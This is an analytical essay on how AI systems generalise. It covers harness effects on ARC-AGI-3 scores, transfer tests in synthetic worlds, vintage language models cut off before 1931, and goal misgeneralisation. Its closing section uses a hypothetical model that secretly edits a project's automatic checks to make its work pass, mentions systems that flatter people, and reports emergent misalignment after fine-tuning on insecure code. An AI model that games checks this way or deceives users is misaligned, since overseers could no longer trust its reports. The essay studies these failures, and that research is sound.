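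ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a short set of rules. The model wrote down how the game worked as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Such rules can be far shorter than a list of the situations they cover. A frame has 4,096 cells, each of which can be any of 16 colours, so there are 2^16,384 possible frames, far too many to list with a good move for each. But if the game is about a block that slides until it hits a wall, one sentence stating that rule covers all of them.

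The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. It solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

This is a little like Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs, although the models guess and test a few rules instead of considering every program. The network trained on orbits, which had data only on planets, failed to do this. GPT-6 Astra succeeded partly because it had learned from human writing what a rule is, how to write one down and how to check it.

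The models learned without any change to their weights in response to the games. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a smaller system that does this using an open-source language model on a single graphics card with no internet access. It tries a few actions to test an idea about the game, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. When its working memory fills up, it can start afresh and read the files. It scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. A model whose training is finished can therefore learn a good deal in an unfamiliar world through in-context learning and notes, much as an adult does.

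Some of the rise may be due to preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how developers could beat the foundation's earlier puzzles without improving a model's general ability to learn. They could have the model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions that a program had checked. The foundation also suspects that models had been trained on a lot of ARC data. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly wrote that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, although the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

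Developers can't train a model on the unpublished games, but they could train it on thousands of similar ones. By Chollet's standard of developer-aware generalisation, the developers would then deserve some of the credit. However, the model would still have to work out the rules of each new game for itself. The practice would teach it how to learn within one family of worlds, which is a real ability, even if it is narrower than a score of 100% suggests.

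### One model, several scores

A language model can't play a game without a harness, the software that shows it each frame, stores its memory and carries out its moves. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses.

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves, with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI used a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced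 about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize replied that it leaves out company-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly, according to The Decoder. But by September it was publishing results from two kinds of harness. In its standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

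| Model, with its month of release in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's 4 December results, as Faisal reports them. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. That score presumably comes from an adapter, since the model's standard score was 81.2%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the other.

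Thinking for longer raised GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. It also cut the cost of the whole test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves. In the adapter, the model scored between 98% and 100% at every effort level from medium to maximum. A model needs long thought much more when it has to reconstruct its understanding at every move than when it can remember it.

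Under Sutton and Barto's convention, a harness is part of the model's environment, as a body is part of a brain's. The dispute therefore concerns one trained system that performs very differently in two settings, which is what Chollet's view of intelligence would predict. But the adapter only gives the model back its own earlier thoughts, without adding any information about the game. This is more like restoring the model's memory than supplying intelligence from outside, and the higher scores seem a fairer comparison with the human testers, who could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. The standard scores are still useful for comparing how well models manage with only their notes.

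*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes another harness that gives the model more help. The model must decide which parts of the grid are objects, write a program that reproduces how they move, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. On the published games, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.4% in this harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's and 38.3% in OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99%.

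Part of that gain came from reruns. If a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score, whereas the human testers had one attempt. The harness also supplied a method, which Chollet would count as a prior from the developers. This prior is very general, since it contains nothing about any particular game, and human scientists also learn their methods from other people. GPT-5.6 Sol could already write and test programs, so the harness seems mainly to have made it use abilities it didn't apply on its own. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra was writing compact rules without this harness.

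Many models that do well on static puzzles still do poorly on the games. In ARC Prize's results, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on the puzzles and 6% on the games in October. A better harness might raise the low scores, but the tasks also differ, which matters for any transfer test. Whoever designs a static puzzle chooses examples that reveal the rule, whereas a game player has to decide what to try and can miss a rule by never taking the action that would reveal it.

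### Worlds with fewer human conventions

People designed the ARC games for other people to play, so some of the games' rules may be easy for a model that has learned human habits. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) created worlds that depend less on such habits. They also trained their networks from scratch, so they knew exactly what each network had been trained on.

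Each world is a 6-by-6 grid of the numbers 1 to 6. As in Sudoku, every row and column must contain each number once. Each world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. One rule, for example, makes every number in row 6 three more than the number in the same column of row 1, wrapping around to 1 after 6. A 1 in row 1 therefore requires a 4 in row 6, and a 5 requires a 2. The network must complete a partly filled grid, and only a fully correct grid counts.

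Gangloff and Hůla trained three versions of a network with just over a million weights. One version received a coded statement of the extra rules with each puzzle, another received two solved grids from the same world, and the third, a baseline, received no information about the rules. The baseline can still solve many puzzles because the numbers already in the grid give some clues.

They then tested the networks on four levels of novelty:

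- **A new puzzle** from a world that the network had trained on.
- **A new combination of rules.** A network might train on worlds with rules A, B and C, with A and D, and with B and D, then face a world with A, B and D.
- **A new pairing.** The network knows both rules but has never met them in the same world.
- **A new rule.** The network has met the parts of the rule but not the whole. For instance, it may have seen row 6 exceed row 1 by one or two, and other pairs of rows differ by three, but never row 6 exceed row 1 by three.

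The new rules also differed in whether the network had seen every *pair* of their parts together during training. In the hardest case, training included rules linking rows and other rules about columns, but no rule linking columns.

| What is new | No information | Stated rules | Two solved grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 61% | 99% | 95% |
| Combination of rules | 65% | 99% | 95% |
| Pairing of rules | 63% | 68% | 82% |
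| Rule, with every pair of parts familiar | 57% | 79% | 91% |
| Rule, with some parts never seen together | 52% | 35% | 65% |

The networks easily handled new combinations, and the stated rules were slightly more useful than the solved grids. But on rules whose parts had never appeared together, the network given the stated rules did much worse than the baseline network, which was given no information. Gangloff and Hůla repeated this comparison on six other sets of training and test worlds. In all six, the network given stated rules scored 9 to 17 percentage points below the baseline, and the network given solved grids scored 8 to 15 points above the baseline.

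They think the network had come to depend on the statement, which was always correct and complete during training, so the network never had to look for clues in the grid. When a statement combined parts in an unfamiliar way, the network misread it and had no other method to use. Training had forced the network with no information to look for clues, and the one with solved grids to infer rules.

To test this explanation, they trained another network, stating the rules in only half of the puzzles. This raised the score on the hardest rules from 35% to 59%, above the baseline, and lowered the score on new combinations by only about two points. Adding training worlds with other links between columns also helped. When these worlds were as common as they would naturally be, the network with stated rules went from 17.5 points below the baseline to 22 points above it.

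A person who understood links between rows would probably understand a link between columns as soon as someone described it, but for these networks such a link was stranger than a new mixture of four familiar rules. How unfamiliar a world is therefore depends on the learner's training as well as on the world, and a tester who doesn't know what a system was trained on can easily misjudge it. However, Gangloff and Hůla tested tiny networks that couldn't act or experiment, and they didn't test language models. A large model has been trained on a vast number of combinations, which may be one reason it can handle rules that a small network can't.

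In *Alien Biology*, Oblinger proposes a test that language models could take without relying on what they know about the Earth. A computer would first learn the general structure of biological systems, such as chemical cycles that keep a quantity stable. It would then generate new organisms with different molecules and processes, and give them invented names. The model being tested might have to cure a disease in one of these organisms. It could take measurements, apply heat and run experiments, but it couldn't see the program that controls the organism. The tester could make the task harder by adding molecules or more levels of organisation, from cells to ecosystems.

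Oblinger assumes that the model has already learned from human texts how to isolate a variable and test a hypothesis. The test is how far it can extend those methods. Similarly, multiplying ten-digit numbers takes the same knowledge as multiplying two-digit ones, but is much harder to do without mistakes. Oblinger predicts that current AI systems will fail when they have to form new concepts and then build further concepts on them. GPT-6 Astra's success at inventing notation for each game makes this prediction less likely, but most people who finish a game do so within 20 minutes, and it requires far fewer layers of ideas than a biology that might take years to understand. Even a model that passed would be like a trained biologist on another planet, so its success would tell us little about how a newborn would do there.

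### How alien these worlds are

Games with new rules are more unfamiliar than new levels of an old game, but a world can be unfamiliar in several ways. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish new tasks from new environments. A new task changes the goal or the starting point, while a new environment changes the available actions, how the world responds to them, what the agent can observe or what feedback it receives. They wrote that the performance of language agents often collapses when the environment changes. The ARC-AGI-3 results since September are strong evidence that the best models no longer have this weakness when the main change is in how the world responds. However, the games keep the same grid and the same few controls, whereas putting a learner in an octopus's body would also change its actions and senses.

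The games also demand little perception, because a model receives each frame as text listing the colour of every cell. A brain in an octopus's body would have to form its own description of the world from the signals of unfamiliar eyes and suckers. A model could therefore be excellent at discovering rules and still fail the perceptual part of the octopus test.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how different two environments, *E* and *E′*, are:

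*d*(*E*, *E′*) = the largest difference between an agent's likely records in *E* and in *E′*, over all the ways the agent could behave

A record lists everything the agent observes, does and receives as feedback. If *d* is zero, an agent couldn't tell the two worlds apart through any behaviour the test allows. But a large *d* doesn't mean a learner would find the second world hard. Swapping red and blue throughout a game would change almost every record, yet most learners could cope immediately. ARC Prize's comparison of program lengths is more useful here, since a program for the original game would need only one more line to swap the colours.

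By either standard, all the worlds in these tests keep a good deal that is familiar:

| Test | What is unfamiliar | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Rules and goals | Objects, space, falling and bouncing |
| Gangloff and Hůla's grids | Rules and combinations of rules | The basic Sudoku-like grid |
| Alien Biology | Molecules, processes and names | Organisms, stable cycles, scientific method |
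| Simulated orbits | Everything, for an untrained network | Our own law of gravity |

The foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 also removed or revised any game that people found too difficult, so every world in it has rules that at least two ordinary people could discover in a single session. This makes the comparison with people fair, but even a perfect score can't show whether a model could understand a world that people couldn't. Gangloff and Hůla likewise chose rules that resemble familiar variants of Sudoku.

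In the ARC games, nothing attacks the model while it is thinking, the rules stay the same from one level to the next, and losing a game does no lasting harm. The octopus in the thought experiment would have only one of these advantages, stable laws. The ARC results support Yudkowsky's claim that a general learner can cope with unfamiliar order, but only for worlds that give the learner plenty of time.

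According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. This would make the test more demanding, but not necessarily make its worlds stranger. To create stranger worlds, researchers could generate rules at random, as Lee and colleagues did with their grids, and keep every world that some program can master, whether or not people can. If finished models did well where people failed, the result couldn't be explained by the selection of worlds that people can master. The models would still know how to experiment from human writing. Even vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, have read many accounts of people experimenting.

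## Whether models cut off in the past can reach later discoveries

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a test for general AI. Researchers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* report on the proposal and the first attempts at such tests. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) suggests using other breakthroughs in the same way, such as special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

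To pass Hassabis's test, a model would have to find Einstein's field equations or something equivalent:

*R*ᵢₖ − ½ *g*ᵢₖ *R* = −*κ* *T*ᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time. On the right, *T*ᵢₖ describes the energy and momentum present, and *κ* is a constant. Newton treated gravity as a force that pulls objects off a straight path, but in Einstein's theory a falling object follows the straightest possible path through curved spacetime.

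This test changes the learner's world much less than the octopus case does. The language, culture and physics are still ours, and only the stock of knowledge differs. Researchers train the network from scratch, so strictly speaking they are moving a learner, but nobody doubts that it can learn from old books. The open question is whether the trained system can then reach an idea that the books don't contain. The test therefore bears mainly on whether abilities carry over beyond the training context, and hardly at all on whether one learner can cope with many kinds of world.

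Whether such models can reach later discoveries also bears on Chollet's argument that human ability is stored in civilisation. He imagined nearly the same brain growing up in two periods 10,000 years apart. Researchers can run this comparison with AI by training one copy of a network on old text and another on modern text.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a vintage model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web.

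Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. The gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, and the two models were similar on basic language and number tasks. Part of the remaining gap may come from poor transcription. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, training on the output of ordinary scanning software gave 30% of the performance that human transcriptions gave with the same amount of computation. Simple clean-up rules raised the figure to 70%. The comparison between the twins therefore doesn't separate the effect of lacking later knowledge from the effect of transcription errors.

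Levine and colleagues also measured how surprising later events were to talkie, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions from a *New York Times* feature on historical events. The measure is:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the description) / (length of the description in bytes)

If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 1 in 2^100, the surprise is 1 bit per byte. Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for several vintage models on a different set of events, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat.

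These results show that the cutoffs mostly worked. They are weaker evidence about foresight, because a description can be surprising for its wording alone. Someone in 1930 who foresaw space travel would still have found "NASA" an unlikely string of letters. Talkie's answers about the future are also unimpressive. It rated a second world war unlikely, though its answer mentioned "smouldering animosities" in Europe. It also predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days by 2026, when the fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five. It seems to have been repeating older books instead of extrapolating from its own time.

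A more revealing test was whether vintage models could learn Python, a programming language from 1991. Each model was given a few example programs in its input and then had 100 attempts at each new problem, with one correct attempt counting as success. This standard is generous, because a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve the problem 63% of the time. The vintage models still did far worse than their modern twins, whose training data included code from the web, but the vintage models' results improved slowly with size.

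All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, the example encoded a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, though with 100 attempts and so few symbols to change, luck could also explain it. Even if it wasn't luck, the result would show only that a model can learn a later invention when someone demonstrates it, which is much easier than inventing it.

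### Later knowledge in old text

A model can't rediscover something that was already in its training data. When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his laws. According to 张, talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

Later facts get into old text in several ways. A library may hold a 1925 book in a 1960 edition with a new preface, or record the wrong date of publication. Luo and colleagues found another while building TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a 1913 cutoff. Their largest source sometimes dated a journal by its first issue, so volumes published long after 1913 passed the filter. They traced the model's knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to one such volume.

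They also measured leakage by asking several vintage models about historical events. The chat version of talkie gave some correct information about roughly nine of 1,025 events after its cutoff (0.9%), but did not give the right year for any of them. However, it gave correct information about only 53% of the events before its cutoff, so it had probably read about more later events than it could recall. Even if leakage is low on average, a single stray physics textbook in the training data could spoil a test of rediscovery.

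Training a model to hold conversations can also bring in modern habits. Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals and encyclopedias to train talkie for conversation, but then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge its answers, and they accept that this introduced some modern habits. Luo and colleagues were stricter, taking every answer in their training examples from old documents and rejecting any that contained words missing from the source passage, apart from a few common ones such as "the".

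Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a test in which researchers gave a 20-billion-weight OpenAI model pairs of rival explanations and asked which one was a reinterpretation of existing ideas. Three pairs came from the history of science and two were invented. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced them.

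Relativity was the exception. The model always picked Einstein's interpretation over Lorentz's older theory, even when the theories were disguised. It may have judged the two ideas well or simply recognised them, and it's hard to tell which because the model was trained on histories of the subject.

### Hla's pre-1900 model

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on text from before 1900 to see whether it could reach quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. According to 张, Hla gave the model observations that physicists could already make at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that later helped Einstein towards general relativity.

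The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This resembles the light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905, but Einstein also said how much energy each quantum carries. In his account, the most energy an electron can have as it leaves the metal is:

*K* = *hf* − *W*

Here *f* is the frequency of the light, *h* is a constant and *W* is the energy an electron needs to escape. Brighter light of the same colour delivers more quanta, so it frees more electrons without making the fastest ones any faster. The idea of separate pulses doesn't explain this unless the energy of each pulse depends on frequency. The idea also wasn't entirely new in 1900, since Newton had described light as a stream of particles. The model could also have picked up a modern idea, because Hla had trained it to converse using answers from a modern language model, as Luo and colleagues note.

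More often the model failed completely. It wrote sentences that sounded like physics but mostly imitated the language of old books, and it did not connect the observations.

It would be hard to expect more from a model this weak. Luo and colleagues tested several vintage models on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday scene. Guessing gives 25%. They selected questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose.

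| Model | Weights | Latest training text | Modern wording | Old-fashioned wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 32% | 36% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 36% | 40% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 2019 | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 66% | 54% |

Some of the vintage models' apparent weakness comes from being tested in modern English, which is unfamiliar to them. Qwen3-4B leads talkie by 15 percentage points in modern wording but by only two in old-fashioned wording. Still, GPT-1900 did only modestly better than guessing in either style. A model that often fails to predict everyday actions, such as what a cook would do next, is very unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, whatever the limits of language models in general.

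The training text also contains little of the most relevant material. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, though many of its books also deal with science. Einstein wrote his early papers in German, while the main vintage models are trained mostly on English, so a model trained on an English library up to 1911 wouldn't have had the same material Einstein had.

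Larger models may help. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest historical models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models trained on text from before 1918, also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 and only 4 billion weights each.

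### The step from experience to axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a model's size isn't the main problem. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what a rule implies in a particular case, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction proposes a cause or principle to explain something surprising. He thinks language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but can't perform the kind of abduction that produced general relativity.

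He argues that induction couldn't have produced general relativity because Newton's theory had almost no errors to learn from. Experiments had shown that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the mass on which gravity acts, to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. He also rules out deduction, because it needs axioms to start from.

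Einstein began working toward general relativity in 1907 by imagining what people would feel in different situations. Someone falling from a roof feels weightless. Someone in a box accelerating through empty space sees objects dropped together hit the floor at the same time, whatever they are made of, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks a system trained only on text can't make this step because it has no physical experience to draw on in imagining these situations.

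He concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he also accepts that models can perform ordinary abduction, such as choosing the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms. He denies that they can perform "manipulative abduction", the invention of a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

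The argument about errors is strongest against a system that only fits measurements, like the network that learned to predict planets' positions without finding Newton's law. A language model is also trained on written arguments. By 1911 physicists knew that Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, which fits badly with special relativity. Zahavy himself says that a conceptual conflict led Einstein to look for a new theory, and that an AI could plausibly find such contradictions in the scientific literature. Finding a contradiction is easier than resolving it, but it would at least give the model a problem to work on.

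Zahavy's argument about bodies depends heavily on Einstein's description of his own thinking. That description is good evidence that bodily imagination helped Einstein, but it doesn't show that the discovery required it. The match between inertial and gravitational mass was already in print, and a reader of equations could have asked why two quantities with different definitions always agree. Zahavy could reply that generations of physicists had known about the match without drawing Einstein's conclusion, but they had bodies too, so having a body was clearly not enough.

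Hassabis's 1911 cutoff is also a poor test of Zahavy's argument. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model with the full scientific record up to 1911 could read it. The model would still have a lot to work out, since Einstein didn't realise until 1912 that he needed the mathematics of curvature. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the final equations, but abandoned them because they wrongly thought they conflicted with Newton's law where gravity is weak. This mistake set them back two years, but Zahavy thinks current AI could do that kind of search. A model might therefore pass the 1911 test without challenging his main claim, which would need a cutoff before 1907 to test properly.

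Hla's experiment has a similar problem, because he gave his model the image of the lift, which Zahavy considers the hard part. The model still failed, so it must have been too weak for the steps that Zahavy thinks language models can manage.

### New mathematics

In May 2026 an AI system refuted a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the planetary-orbit study, considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions and didn't just search by brute force. But he adds that the AI combined ideas already in the literature, and he doesn't compare the result to Einstein's leap.

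Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the result doesn't refute it. But he also says that every field needs a jump of some kind, and that in mathematics the raw material is abstract instead of physical. If a system without senses can form new abstractions in mathematics, it is harder to believe that language models lack the ability altogether. The result doesn't affect the narrower claim that new physics requires something like physical experience.

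Open problems have a great advantage over historical tests because their answers aren't in the record and so can't leak from it. But the AI had the whole modern literature to draw on, so its success doesn't show how it would have done with less. Relying on earlier work doesn't disqualify it, though. Einstein did too, and he couldn't have finished general relativity without the geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s.

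### What would count as evidence

Success would be impressive for a model of any size, and especially for a small one. To count against Zahavy's claim, a model trained only on text from before 1907 would have to propose the equivalence principle without hints and work out some of its consequences. The bending of starlight would be a useful check for a model with a 1911 cutoff. In 1911 Einstein calculated that light grazing the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds, but his finished theory gives about twice that. A model that corrected the figure and also explained the drift in Mercury's orbit would have gone beyond anything in its training text.

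The researchers would have to report how many answers the model generated and who chose among them. If a model produces 10,000 theories and a physicist picks out the one that resembles Einstein's, the physicist has supplied much of the judgement. The model should have to choose its own best theory and defend it.

A model's failure to find general relativity is much harder to interpret than a success. Among physicists working in 1911, only Einstein is known to have had the idea and pursued it to the end, with David Hilbert close behind in the last months. A model could therefore fail and still be as general as most people. For this reason, researchers should also test models on easier discoveries. Levine and colleagues suggest Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind photocopiers.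 If larger vintage models reach more of these discoveries than smaller ones do, their failure to find general relativity will seem to be due to insufficient scale.

The strongest evidence for Chollet and others who attribute ability to the human record could come from comparing two models of similar strength, one vintage and one modern, that do equally well on problems from their own periods. If the modern model kept solving open problems while the vintage one found nothing new, much of the modern model's creativity would seem to come from the modern record. Talkie is far too weak for this comparison, and a model like the original ChatGPT would be too.

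Old text may run out before vintage models become strong enough to reach later discoveries. Researchers could make up for some of the shortage by having a computer generate millions of problems in the mathematics of 1911 and check the answers. This would give a model practice in reasoning without exposing it to later physics.

Researchers could test Zahavy's explanation by training two copies of a strong network on the same text from before 1907 and letting one of them also act in a simulated world that obeys Newton's laws. The simulation wouldn't need any later physics, because objects in an accelerating box would fall together under Newton's laws too. If only the copy with the simulation proposed the equivalence principle, and did so in repeated runs, that would be strong evidence that physical experience supplies what text lacks.

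## Whether adapting to strange worlds predicts how an AI behaves among people

Transfer tests measure whether a system can succeed, but its behaviour also depends on its goals. A model that worked out general relativity from old books would be a remarkable reasoner, but neither that success nor a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would show whether it would deceive its users.

### The missing premise

An optimist might expect an AI that copes with alien rules to apply human norms sensibly in situations nobody has met before. A pessimist might expect the same AI to outwit us. Both reason from ability to conduct, roughly like this:

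1. The system quickly learned to succeed in an alien world.
2. So it is good at finding out how an unfamiliar world responds to its actions.
3. So it will also be good at finding out how people respond.
4. So it will behave well (or badly) among people.

The second and third steps are open to doubt because the alien world might happen to suit the system's priors better than human society does, but further tests could support these steps. The last step needs a premise about what the system will aim at among people and which methods it will refuse to use. Here, a system's aim is whatever outcome its behaviour reliably tends toward, whether or not it has anything like desires.

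Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models understand a software project equally well. An honest repair has a 70% chance of passing the project's automatic checks, and secretly editing the checks has a 95% chance. One model assigns a value of 1 to passing and 0 to everything else, so it edits the checks. The other assigns the same value to passing but subtracts 0.5 for tampering. For that model, tampering is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and the honest repair is worth 0.70, so it makes the repair. In a puzzle game with no way to tamper, the two models would make the same moves and get the same score.

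A good learner will correct a false belief about how a world works, because the belief will eventually lead to a wrong prediction that the learner notices. But a bad aim may not cause any wrong predictions. A system that flatters people to win their approval, for example, may predict their reactions perfectly.

Ability still matters for conduct, because a system can't deliberately avoid harm that it doesn't foresee. A more competent system causes fewer accidents, but it can do much more damage if it has the wrong aim.

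### An agent that ran past the coin

Video games provided the first clear demonstrations that an AI can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, in which a figure starts at the left of the screen and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A computer generated many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

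The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, running to the right and going to the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour learning either one, and running to the right seems to have been easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system keeps its skill in a new setting but competently pursues the wrong goal. They found it in three other games as well:

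| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Keys and chests | Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

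In the maze with a line, it isn't obvious that the agent made a mistake, because its training never established whether the colour or the shape mattered. A person might have chosen the gem too. The agents that collected keys failed more clearly, since half of the keys were useless in the test. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys they had already collected, shown in a corner of the screen.

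The agent's aim was inconsistent within its own network, which had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward would follow. In 950 images from CoinRun, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimates, which were highest next to the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, whereas it would have stopped there if it had been aiming for the place with the highest estimate.

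A simple success rate can hide a wrong aim, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its baseline agent collected the moved coin 55.5% of the time. The normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. An agent that ignored coins might do about as well, so a success rate of 59% is weak evidence that an agent has partly learned to seek them.

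Langosco and colleagues therefore offer a way to tell a wrong aim from a lack of skill. They compare two explanations of the path *τ* that a system takes through a new environment:

*p*_agt(*τ*) = the probability of the path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over the possible goals

*p*_dev(*τ*) = the probability of the path if the system is following a set of responses that no goal has shaped

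If the reward is low but *p*_agt(*τ*) is higher than *p*_dev(*τ*) on average, the system has misgeneralised its goal. The researchers calculated both quantities for a small grid world. The chance of being goal-directed was over 99.9% for a system that walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The researchers accept that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds.

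More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Agents sought the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere in a new level. In the 2023 study, an agent that kept learning in the new levels without rewards there also generalised to the coin correctly.

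These remedies depend on knowing which features of the training context could mislead the agent. CoinRun's designers wanted to test generalisation, so they varied the obstacles in the original levels, but not the position of the coin. Someone preparing an AI for an entirely new kind of world would have to guess which features to vary.

The agents in these experiments were also small networks that had not been trained on text. A language model has learned what a coin is and can follow an instruction to fetch one, so developers can settle many such ambiguities by telling it what they want. But language models can surprise their developers in another way. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow task such as writing bad code starts to behave badly in other situations too.

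### From bad code to bad conduct

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues took language models that developers had already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. The models began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

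The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code presented as teaching material. Neither had the same effect. Insecure code didn't make the models behave badly when there was an innocent reason for writing it, so their conduct apparently depended on what the code implied about the person who wrote it.

*Selective Generalization* reproduced the effect without code, by training a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on harmful medical advice. The researchers then looked for ways to confine the bad behaviour to medical questions. They added about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers on other subjects, and compared how well different training methods kept the medical behaviour while preserving good behaviour on other subjects.

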